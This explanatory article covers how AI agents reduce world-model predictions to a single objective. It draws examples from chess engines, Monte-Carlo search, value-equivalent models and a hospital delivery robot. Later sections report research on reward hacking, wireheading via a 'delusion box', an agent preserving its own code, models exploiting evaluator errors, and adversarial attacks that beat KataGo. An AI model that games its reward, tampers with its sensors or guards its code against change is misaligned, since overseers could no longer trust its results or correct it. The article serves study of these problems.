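# Single-number objectives in AI: how agents reduce a world model to one value, and what is lost

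## World models, objectives and the single number used to choose

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an aim. Chess engines, delivery robots and language models that operate a computer are all agents. An agent that plans first predicts what its possible actions would lead to. These predictions can be very detailed, but the agent often chooses by comparing one number per option and taking the option with the highest number.

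An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. In the standard form of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback, the objective is a scalar, meaning a single number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward is enough to account for intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) and want agents to receive a vector, a list with a separate number for each aim.

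### The parts of a decision

A world model is an agent's internal means of predicting the results of its actions. Research communities use the term in several senses, as the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out, but the shared idea is a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a world model mathematically as any approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A world model can take its own predictions as inputs to produce a rollout, a predicted sequence of many steps. Some models predict future images or sensor readings, while others predict compressed internal states, which *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes as requiring less computation and usually being more useful for planning. Designers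 choose the model's form, and most of its content comes from training on recorded experience.

A prediction of this kind does not rate the predicted outcome as good or bad. In reinforcement learning, that rating starts with the reward, the number given for one step of experience or for one finished answer. The designer normally supplies it. For example, a designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly might set the reward at −1 for every step the robot spends inside. A designer can also have a learned component compute the reward. A passage from the essay *The Era of Experience*, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, sketches a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs a scalar reward.

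The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones often discounted. In symbols, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the designer picks γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

An agent cannot observe future rewards, so it learns a value function from experience to estimate the return expected from a given situation onward. The comments under *My AGI threat model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrate how value differs from reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for being high up. Near the top of a slide, its reward is high, but the value of its position is low because it will soon be at the bottom. Errors can arise in either the reward or the value function. The designer may write a reward that doesn't match the intention, or training may produce a value function that mispredicts the return from a good reward.

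A heuristic value is a quick, approximate score for a situation, which an agent uses when looking further ahead would take too much computation. The classic example is a chess engine, which cannot search an ordinary position to the end of the game, so it searches some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. A handwritten scoring rule conventionally counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and adds terms for factors such as king safety and control of the centre. Such a rule scores only the current position on the board, so it misjudges positions where a capture is about to happen. Most strong engines now use a trained neural network to compute the score. This trained score is also a value function if it estimates the return, and is called a heuristic because of how the engine uses it.

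In decision theory, the study of rational choice, utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that preferred prospects have higher expected utility. These numbers describe preferences that already exist, whereas a designer who writes a reward starts with numbers and gets whatever preferences they imply. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own and gets a meaning only through the preferences to which the whole scheme of rewards refers. Doubling every utility, or adding 50 to each, leaves the preferences unchanged.

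The last part is the policy, a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation. An agent may compute each action by planning, or training may produce a policy that maps situations directly to actions. A trained policy need not compute the number when the agent acts, because training has already used it to favour some behaviours over others. Training can preserve predictive knowledge in the policy better than it preserves the number. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximate world model, with a bound on the error. The theorem gives no useful bound for agents whose goals reach only one step ahead.

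Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an architecture that LeCun proposed while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A world model predicts plausible future states, and a cost module converts them into a single number that represents the agent's discomfort. The cost module has a fixed part, which designers write and training cannot alter, and a trained part called the critic, which predicts future values of the fixed part. An actor module then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated future cost and carries out the first action. The world model is by far the most complex component, but its predictions affect the choice of action only through that single number.

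### A delivery robot with three plans

A small example shows what is lost. A hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Its world model predicts the trip time in minutes and the chance of a collision for each of three routes. The designer's rule scores each route as minus the trip time, minus 100 times the chance of a collision. The last column gives the scores with a penalty of 300 instead of 100.

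| Plan | Minutes | Chance of collision | Score, penalty 100 | Score, penalty 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 5 | 0.05 | −10 | −20 |
| C | 7 | 0.02 | −9 | −13 |

Under the original rule, the robot takes plan C. Plans A and B tie, although A is slow and safe while B takes half the time and hits something on one trip in twenty. If the hospital raises the collision penalty to 300, the robot takes plan A. It takes B when the penalty is below about 67, C from there up to 150, and A above 150. By setting the penalty at 100, the designer judged that avoiding one collision is worth 100 minutes of delivery time.

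Suppose the robot stored only its original scores, −10, −10 and −9. No calculation could update them for the new penalty, because one −10 should stay the same and the other should become −20, and the stored scores don't show which is which. A robot that stored the pairs, (10, 0), (5, 0.05) and (7, 0.02), needs only three subtractions. A robot that kept the world model could also rerun its predictions, so scoring early is mainly a problem when the detail is permanently lost or difficult to regenerate.

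The pairs are also a summary. If a hospital later wants to count a collision with a patient more heavily than one with a laundry cart, it cannot separate the two using the figure 0.05. How much detail to keep depends on which changes in priorities the designer expects.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the tie between A and B profile aliasing. With equal weights, answers that score [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1] on three rewards all get the same total. The effect is worse in training than in a choice between stored plans, because the procedure that updates the policy uses only the total. A model can raise the total by getting the format and length of its answers right before it has learned to answer correctly.

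### Four reductions

The robot's score looks like one operation, but it contains several, and each discards something different.

Many features become one score. Minutes and collisions are different sorts of thing, and the penalty of 100 sets an exchange rate between them. Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, built a robot planner that does this openly. Their world model takes an image, a proposed sequence of actions and a question about the future, such as whether the gripper will be touching the block. For each question the designer specifies a desired answer and a weight, and the value of a plan is

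V = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ,

where each p is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. Planning with this score raised average success from 14.4% to 81.6% in one simulated environment and from 45.3% to 76.0% in another. For a narrow task whose questions the designer has chosen well, the sum evidently retains enough. The system also computes the separate answers before it adds them, so a designer who dislikes the weights can change them without retraining the model.

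An agent reduces many possible futures to one number by averaging their returns. Suppose a trip's return loses 1 point for each minute and 100 for each collision. Plan A returns −10 on every trip. Plan B returns −5 on nineteen trips out of twenty and −105 on the twentieth, so it also averages −10, although no single trip returns that amount. The average does not show the −105, which anyone who cares about the worst case will want to see.

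The score adds up the penalties from each moment. Plan A's ten minutes count as ten penalties of 1, and without a discount, it makes no difference whether a penalty comes early or late. Abel and Ho describe combining rewards across time and possible outcomes as a choice about how to construct value, which the rewards do not determine.

The order of these operations also matters. Suppose the robot carries one item per trip, either a medicine or a meal, and a ward needs both, so the utility of a shift is the smaller of the two counts. A shift that delivers four medicines and four meals scores 4. If the designer instead applies the rule to each trip and adds the results, the shift scores 0, because each trip delivers only one kind of item. Averaging the counts across shifts before applying the rule can make the score too high. A robot that delivers eight medicines and no meals on half its shifts,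 and eight meals and no medicines on the rest, averages four of each, which gives a score of 4 although every shift scores 0.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) sets out these choices formally. Single-objective reinforcement learning scores each step and adds the scores by default. The paper considers this appropriate when a combination at a single moment matters by itself, for instance because it is dangerous. For preferences about fairness or risk over a whole outcome, it recommends applying the utility function to each complete course of events and then averaging the results.

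A single-number objective combines the aims of different people. A patient waiting for medicine wants speed and a visitor on crutches wants an empty corridor. A penalty of 100 fixes the trade-off between them, even though neither person appears in the objective. Vamplew and colleagues argue that any decision affecting several stakeholders has several objectives, but decision theory offers no neutral way to add them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two people who rank three holiday destinations identically and accept the same gambles among them. One may find the top destination a dream come true, while the other may think it the best of a bad lot. Their preferences don't reveal this difference, so a designer who wants to add their utilities has to make a further assumption about how one person's gains compare with another's.

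### Ranking options and summarising them early

None of this shows that an agent should avoid numbers when it chooses. To choose the best option, it needs a ranking. A ranking of finitely many options can be expressed in numbers if it is complete and transitive, according to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Complete means that the ranking compares every pair, and transitive means that if Y is at least as good as X and Z is at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X. Each option's number can be the count of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. Under the original penalty, plan C gets 3 and plans A and B get 2 each. Under the stricter one, A gets 3, C gets 2 and B gets 1. Philosophers dispute whether reasonable preferences always meet the two conditions, but when they do, assigning a number at the end loses nothing the choice required.

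Numbers assigned this late, however, record only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them, so an agent cannot sensibly average them. The encyclopedia compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. Changing the best outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which favours the second gamble. To get numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, the theorist has to ask about gambles. If someone is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75.

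The earlier a designer introduces the single number, the more that number must represent correctly. A number assigned at the end only has to rank the options in the right order. One assigned to each possible outcome before averaging must also reflect how strongly one outcome is preferred to another. If it is assigned before anyone has decided how to trade one goal against another, it also fixes those trade-offs. The dispute over scalar objectives is therefore about when the reduction happens, what it discards and how hard the agent maximises the result.

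Current systems differ in when they reduce outcomes to a single number. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which concerns language-model agents in text-based environments, a world model predicts the next observation for each distinct candidate action, and a learned critic then values the predicted successor state. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) omits the explicit prediction of what happens next. Its models serve agents that write machine-learning programs, and they learn from the results of earlier runs to predict an action's reward before it runs. This is sensible if nobody will ever need to know anything but the reward. However, anyone who later wants to judge the programs by a different measure will have no predicted outcomes to apply it to.

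*SiLR* (2026) gives some evidence of what can be lost by reducing several measures to one number early. It tested tool-using language-model agents that had to bring a system back within its constraints, with a gate that admitted or rejected each proposed step. With a gate that compared the different kinds of violation separately, the system recovered in all 21 cases. With the best gate that first combined the violations into one number, it recovered in 9, and the paper attributes the failures to plateaus on which some violations remained. The choice of number also mattered when it was used as a training reward. When the violations differed greatly in scale, rewarding a plain count of violations produced recovery in 80% of runs, while rewarding their total severity produced none. When the violations were coupled, the rates were 12% and 4% respectively. These stress tests were built to include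 conflicts between constraints, so they provide little evidence about tasks where one measure dominates.

An error in the score matters more when the agent searches more plans. With three plans to choose from, a slightly wrong penalty delays the hospital by a few minutes or adds a little risk. A planner that searches millions of plans is more likely to find one that scores well only because the score is wrong. This is one route to reward hacking, in which an agent raises the score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose.

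## Computing a value for predicted futures

Chess programs are a simple example of the whole procedure because the rules of chess provide a perfect world model. Every legal move from a known position has exactly one result. When a program chooses a bad move, the cause is therefore its search or the values it assigned to the positions where the search stopped.

### Searching to a fixed depth

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described the procedure years before any program played a full game. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game can unfold in about 10¹²⁰ ways. A machine that examined a million of these games per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, so it has to stop searching early and score positions in which nobody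 has won yet.

The program lists its legal moves and applies each one to a copy of the board. It does the same with the opponent's replies to each resulting position, and continues in this way to a chosen depth, measured in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. The program scores each position at that depth, then works backward to score the earlier positions. Under this rule, called minimax, a position takes the lowest score among those that follow it if the opponent is to move, and the highest if the program is to move. The program plays the move with the highest resulting score and searches again after the opponent replies. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

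His illustrative scoring rule, in shortened notation, was

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m,

with room for further terms. Each letter is White's count minus Black's. The first six stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w adds up three kinds of weak pawn (doubled, backward and isolated), and m is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so the formula treats checkmate as an enormous loss of material. The weight of 0.1 makes ten extra legal moves worth one pawn. Shannon called the last two weights rough estimates and pointed out that changing the weights would change the machine's style of play.

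An exact score for a chess position would need only three values, for won, drawn or lost. Shannon wanted a graded scale because real players make mistakes, so a player who is a queen ahead can win easily, while one who is a pawn ahead may find it very difficult. The heuristic value therefore also reflects how hard a position is to win, which makes it slightly different from the result under perfect play.

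Two positions can have the same score but very different prospects. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an ending in which White is one pawn ahead and wins easily by bringing the king through a3 to attack Black's pawns. If White has an extra pawn on b4 and Black has one on b5, a material count still gives +1, but the game is a draw because the white pawn blocks one of the squares beyond a3 and the black pawn guards another. The programs of the time would have missed the win even in the first position. They searched five plies and moved the king to the centre, because the score favoured a central king, and from there every further king move lowered the score.

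### Stopping at the wrong moment

A material count is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and the program stops there, the formula puts White 9 points ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next move. Shannon proposed a second function to detect such positions. It returned 1 if, for example, a piece was under attack by a less valuable one, and 0 if the position was roughly stable. The program would follow a line until the function returned 0, for at least two moves and at most about ten. Later programs used a version of this called quiescence search, which typically continues with captures until no capture would change the material balance.

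*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) showed that errors still arise from the interaction between the scoring rule and the rule for stopping, and named them the horizon effect. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells Berliner's best-known example, in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. A human player can see that the bishop is lost. A program that searches three plies first tries retreating it to b3 and finds that a black pawn advance traps it there. It then tries pushing a pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the three plies are over. No capture wins the bishop immediately, so the quiescence search scores the bishop as safe. White has given up a pawn and will still lose the bishop.

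On the next move, the program may use the same calculation and give up a rook for a bishop, which again pushes the loss beyond the third ply. Berliner reported seeing programs continue like this for five or six moves and turn a large advantage into a hopeless position.

The opposite error is to take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn close to promotion and can win a knight for it within three plies. White must then force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, Black could no longer give up the knight for the pawn, and White would get a queen. The program takes the knight because the larger gain lies beyond its search. Berliner suggested leaving the pawn out of the material count until the program had compared the ways of using it.

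An early fix was to extend the best line by two plies and check that its advantage remained. This catches threats that take one move to carry out but can miss those that take two. Berliner's program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules throughout the search, so a problem could not disappear by moving from the main search into the quiescence search. It regularly searched to 10 plies when the best programs of the day reached 5, and it solved tactical problems that they could not. It still played weak chess overall, partly because it had little knowledge for judging quiet positions.

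### When deeper search chooses worse

Looking further ahead usually improves play, and *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies that found a strong correlation between the two. Around 1980, however, Donald Beal and Dana Nau found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect researchers call lookahead pathology. In some of these games, the chance of choosing correctly between two moves fell towards one half as the depth increased.

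Searching deeper can make a program's evaluation less accurate. Suppose White has two possible moves, both losing, and the scoring rule labels each position a win or a loss with an independent 10% chance of error. If the program scores White's position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose the program searches two plies ahead, and exactly one of Black's two replies to each move wins for Black. The program wrongly rates a move as winning if it mislabels Black's winning reply and correctly labels the other, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It gets White's position wrong if it overrates either move, which has a probability of 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. If both of Black's replies win, the program must mislabel both to overrate a move, so the error for White's position falls to about 2%.

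Deeper search therefore helps when neighbouring positions tend to have the same value, as they often do in real games. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises work by Nau and others that tied cases where deeper search makes play worse to three conditions: many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and a scoring rule with few distinct values. The problem was not widespread in real games, although it appeared in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) tested another cause by running a program with two scoring rules. Deeper search made play worse when the rule recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it also recognised wins at higher levels.

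Monte-Carlo tree search, the search method used by the Go program AlphaGo, replaces the highest-or-lowest rule with an average. It adds one position at a time to its tree, estimates that position's value, and updates the average of every position on the path to it. If a position has an average of Q after n visits and the new result is R, its new average is (nQ + R)/(n + 1). The search visits promising moves more often, so the average increasingly reflects good play. A constant, c, controls how much the search explores less-visited moves.

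Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether this method can also make worse decisions with more search. They built artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the chance that an alternative to the best move turns a winning position into a losing one. Across a range of these games, more search produced worse decisions. They also used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the critical rate in real chess positions. The rate exceeded 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of their samples.

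They also proved that this happens at a critical rate of 1 even when the program scores every individual position perfectly, provided that c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for a search of N positions. With c that large, the program spreads its visits almost evenly, and the average below the right move approaches the average below the wrong one. The theorem shows that correct scores are not enough if the program combines them badly. But the threshold for 1,000 positions is about 8,500, and programs typically use values near 1. The theorem thus has little bearing on a well-tuned program, and the evidence that the problem matters in practice comes from the experiments.

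### What an average hides

Suppose one plan guarantees a return of 5 and another gives an even chance of 11 or 0. The second has the higher mean, 5.5, so an agent that compares means chooses it. Someone who needs at least 4 to avoid disaster would prefer the first, because the second fails half the time.

The mean is a much better guide when the agent makes the same choice many times and only the total matters. Over 100 independent trials, the safe plan returns a total of 500, while the gamble returns 550 on average and more than 500 about 82% of the time. A hospital delivery robot that makes hundreds of short trips can reasonably average their durations, but the hospital would not want it to accept a rare collision with a patient in exchange for a better average.

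Some search methods keep more than the mean. Berliner's later algorithm B* gives each position an optimistic and a pessimistic score. The program can stop searching when one move's pessimistic score is at least as high as the optimistic score of every other move. In the example above, the gamble's range of 0 to 11 overlaps the certain 5, so the program would have a reason to search further. In the 1990s, Eric Baum and Warren Smith attached a probability distribution to each position at the edge of the search. Their method passes the distributions back through the tree and uses them to decide which positions to examine next. The ranges and distributions direct the search, but the program still has to reduce them to a choice of move.

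Chess programs can also estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position that is certain to be drawn has an expected score of 0, and so does one with an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs only a draw in the last round to win a tournament should prefer the certain draw. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, predicts all three chances, so its users can tell the two positions apart.

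In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns. An ordinary value function learns only the average return, computed as the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos wrote the random return from a situation s as Z(s), which must have the same distribution as R + γZ(s′), where R is the next reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next situation. Their agent for Atari video games divided the possible returns into 51 bins and learned a probability for each. It outperformed comparable agents that learned only averages, although it still chose the action with the highest mean return.

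A designer who cares about bad outcomes can, for instance, average only the worst half of the returns in the stored distribution. The gamble then scores 0 and the certain plan 5. This works directly for a single choice. In a longer task, the distribution describes returns under the policy the agent has been following, so changing how the agent chooses also changes the returns it needs to predict. A distribution also combines the components of each return, so it may show a 5% chance of −105 without showing whether a collision or a long delay caused it.

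### Values learned from play

Until the late 2010s, most chess engines scored positions using rules that programmers wrote and tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move together with one value between −1 and 1. Training pushes that value towards the game's final result, so programmers don't have to assign a score to a knight or an isolated pawn. Monte Carlo tree search averages these values over the positions it explores.

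A Go program that learns only from who won gets little information from each game. If it loses after 200 moves, the result doesn't show which part of the board went wrong. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, trains its network to predict the winner along with other targets, including who will own each point on the board at the end, the final margin and the opponent's next move. Wu found that the ownership and score targets made learning considerably faster. When KataGo chooses a move, its search still compares one number per move, which combines the chance of winning with a smaller term for the margin.

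DeepMind's MuZero also learns the world model. It turns what it observes into an internal state, predicts how each action changes that state, and predicts the reward, value and likely moves. Its original training only required the model to accurately predict those three quantities, which the planner uses. The internal state did not have to reproduce the board or the screen.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a mathematical basis. Planning with values relies on the Bellman update,

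T v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

which computes a new value for situation s from the immediate reward r and the value v of the next situation s′. E is the average over the policy's actions and their possible results. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. The model may leave out anything that makes no difference to those updates.

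Suppose, as in the earlier gamble, that an action leads to a situation worth 11 or a situation worth 0, with equal chances. A model that always predicts one situation worth 5.5 gives the same average, so it is value equivalent for that v. But the model does not contain the two outcomes, so changing the scoring rule will not help a designer who later wants to avoid the bad one. Requiring the model to give correct updates for v² as well would have revealed the difference, because the true average of the squares is 60.5 and the model's is 30.25.

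Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. In an environment with 10 situations and 4 actions, a model of the transitions has 360 free numbers. If the model must be correct for 4 independent policies and 5 independent functions, their theorem limits the set of acceptable models to at most 200 dimensions. With 10 independent functions, that limit falls to zero, and only the true transition probabilities remain.

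Leaving details out of a model can help because its capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues showed that fitting a model to predict transitions as accurately as possible can miss a model that would have given exactly the right value updates. For example, a robot that uses its capacity to predict the pattern of light on the floor may predict the route less well.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the condition further, requiring only that a model give the correct value for each policy. Its predictions about irrelevant features, such as the background of an image, can be wrong, and the best policy according to the model is still the best policy in the real environment. This guarantee requires correct values for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. If even one value is wrong, that policy may be the best one,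 and the agent could miss it. The paper also showed that MuZero's training can be understood as minimising an upper bound on the error in this kind of equivalence, and a modification based on the theory brought a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

The guarantee covers only the reward the designer built the model for. A hospital robot rewarded for speed and safety may learn a model that ignores noise. If the hospital later wants quiet corridors at night, the robot will have no noise predictions to score and will have to learn again from experience.

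In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that any agent with a wide enough range of goals has a world model. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between pairs of goals, such as making a certain transition happen at most k times in n attempts or making it happen more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal more likely to succeed, so an observer can estimate the transition's probability by varying k and finding where the choice switches.

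The two results are compatible because they assume different ranges of goals. An agent with one fixed reward can plan perfectly with a model that omits much of the world. As the range of goals grows, the model can safely omit less, and in both theories it must eventually approach the true transition probabilities. A designer who expects priorities to change therefore has a reason to train the world model on more than the current reward.

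People who inspect or test an agent need details that a value-equivalent model could leave out. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied how to simplify simulated environments for testing AI agents before release. Their simplified models preserve the relationship between every sequence of actions and its outcomes, so no agent, whatever its goals, can distinguish the simplified simulation from the full one. They found a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. The most compact models can use quasi-probabilities, which may be negative, and these make the internal states harder to interpret. The paper also describes models that run backwards in time to trace what led to a bad outcome.

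### Attacks on strong Go programs

A learned value can be very accurate in ordinary games and badly wrong in positions that training rarely produced. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in work published in 2023 by training an adversary to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo was set to play at superhuman strength, though it did not play Go especially well. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high until shortly before the capture. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled amateur learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

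More search made KataGo harder to beat this way but did not remove the weakness. A likely reason is that the value network made the same mistake about many related positions. Averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low. If the network overrates every position in which the ring is in danger, averaging more of them makes the estimate less variable but leaves it too high. The lookahead calculation above assumed independent errors, so that failure and this one need different fixes.

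In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences against the attack. The first was a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on handmade positions containing the attack. The second was a version the researchers trained through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and the third was a Go program they built with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Very few ordinary opponents would find such a strategy, so a program's average playing strength is a poor guide to whether it has this weakness. The result matters most where an opponent or a powerful search is looking for positions that the score gets wrong.

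### Scores for acting and scores for training

All of these game programs compute their numbers while choosing a move. The architecture LeCun proposed in 2022 does the same for machines in general. The fixed part of its cost module keeps several terms separate until it combines them in a weighted sum, and another part of the system, the configurator, can change the weights for different tasks.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, used a simpler planner of this kind to control a robot arm. The designer supplies an image of the desired result. The system converts the image into a list of internal features, predicts the features that various action sequences would produce, and scores each sequence by how far its predicted features are from those of the image. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence and plans again. *Semantic World Models*, also from 2025, instead scored sequences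 by a weighted sum of answers to questions about the future.

Language-model systems can also compute a score when they act. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. When n is large, this method selects strongly for answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. The 2026 agents that use a critic to score the predicted result of each action are closer to a chess program, which scores the positions its moves could lead to.

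Most language models answer without an explicit step that predicts futures and computes a value for them. Training adjusts the model to predict text and then, usually, to produce answers that receive higher rewards. The finished model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software selects one. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to continue in a certain way, and need not estimate how good the result will be. The network might still represent something like a value internally, since training neither requires nor prevents this.

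| System | Score in training | Score when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with a handwritten rule | None required | One for each position at the edge of the search |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | Game results or rewards | Average value for each move |
| V-JEPA 2 controlling a robot | Prediction error | Distance from the goal for each plan |
| Language model with best-of-n | Prediction error, usually also reward | One for each complete answer |
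| Language model alone | Prediction error, usually also reward | None required |

A system can first search for good actions and later act without searching. In the slow mode of LeCun's proposal, the agent searches for good actions and then trains a policy to reproduce them. In the fast mode, the trained policy acts without planning. AlphaZero does something similar when it trains its network to predict the move choices produced by its search. The resulting policy can use the results of many past comparisons without making a new one.

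An objective is easier to correct if the agent uses it while planning than if the agent uses it only in training. The hospital robot from the earlier example took plan C with a collision penalty of 100 and plan A with a penalty of 300. If it plans with the penalty, raising the number to 300 makes it take plan A on its next trip. If training with the old penalty produced a fixed policy, the robot will keep taking plan C until someone retrains or replaces that policy. Deleting the old reward from the training program would not change its behaviour.

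In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training an agent with policy-gradient methods does not necessarily produce an agent that wants reward, although researchers often assume that training with reward does. These methods use reward as a signal to shape the network, making the actions that preceded high reward more likely. A robot that receives reward for delivering medicine may learn to pursue deliveries or may just acquire useful habits. It need not represent the reward signal at all. If the robot never seized control of that signal during training, the training never reinforced that behavior.

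One reply is that the argument depends on the type of agent. MuZero searches for actions with high predicted rewards and values, so predicted return is the target of such a planner's search. Turner limited his claim to methods that train a policy without this kind of planning. But even a planner optimizes its model's prediction of reward, which can differ greatly from the actual result, as it did in the games KataGo lost.

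Ajeya Cotra raised a different difficulty in the same year. A capable model might learn that it is in training and work out what earns reward. In ordinary training, a model that aims to earn reward can behave identically to one that aims to do the task, and so receive the same reward. Where human evaluators make mistakes, the model that aims for reward may score higher by exploiting them, and training could then favour it.

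Turner shows that training an agent with reward does not automatically make it seek reward, though it may. The reward function alone is not enough to tell which kind of agent training has produced. To find out, someone has to observe the agent where earning reward and doing the task require different actions, for example by letting the hospital robot register a delivery without leaving the pharmacy.

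## Choosing what the number measures

A hospital robot that registers a delivery without leaving the pharmacy gets the highest score if its objective counts registrations. A deeper search or a more accurate value function would not help, because the number measures the wrong thing. The designer has to decide whether the objective is computed from the agent's observations, the states of its world model, or particular concepts inside that model.

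The designer of a robot that cleans a flat could penalise the dirt that shows in the camera image, or the dirt that the robot's world model estimates is in the flat, including places outside the camera's view. The designer could also penalise what the residents consider mess, which includes flour on the kitchen floor but not sand in a child's sandpit. This last option comes closest to what the residents want and is the hardest to write down.

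### Scoring what the agent observes

An objective based on observations is easy to write because the designer chose the camera and knows the format of its images. A rule that counts dark specks works before the robot has learned anything about flats. It also gives the same count for the same image, however much the robot learns later.

The weakness is that the robot can reduce the visible dirt to zero without cleaning the floor, by facing a white wall, turning off the lights or hanging a cloth over the lens. When an agent takes control of its own reward signal, researchers call it wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

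In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a short program, and the box runs the program on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. The idealised agent has unlimited computing power, learns about its environment, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

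Suppose the agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1. Let P be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

P > 1/(2 − r),

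if not sooner. When honest work earns 0.8 on average, the threshold is about 83%, and exploring the environment can push P past it.

Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. If an agent's goal is to observe signs of success, it can have the box produce those signs whenever that is quicker than succeeding. An agent that gets utility from predicting its observations can have the box output something predictable. Both cut themselves off from the world, whereas the reward maximiser can alter the reward and leave its other observations intact. The exception was an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, because observations it generates itself teach it little about the world behind the box. However, its goal is to learn, which doesn't help someone who wants a flat cleaned.

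In a further version, the environment could also rewrite the agent's code. For a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argued that the best reward-maximising agent would behave exactly like one whose only aim was to keep its code intact. The box already guarantees the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if the code that uses the box is changed.

Most of these results are informal arguments, with proofs where possible. The agents studied also maximise utility by definition, so the conclusions apply more directly to planners than to trained policies.

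### Scoring the state of the world model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to avoid the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from what happens in the model. In slightly simplified notation,

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z),

where h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible course of events inside the model. The sum weights the utility of each course of events by its probability.

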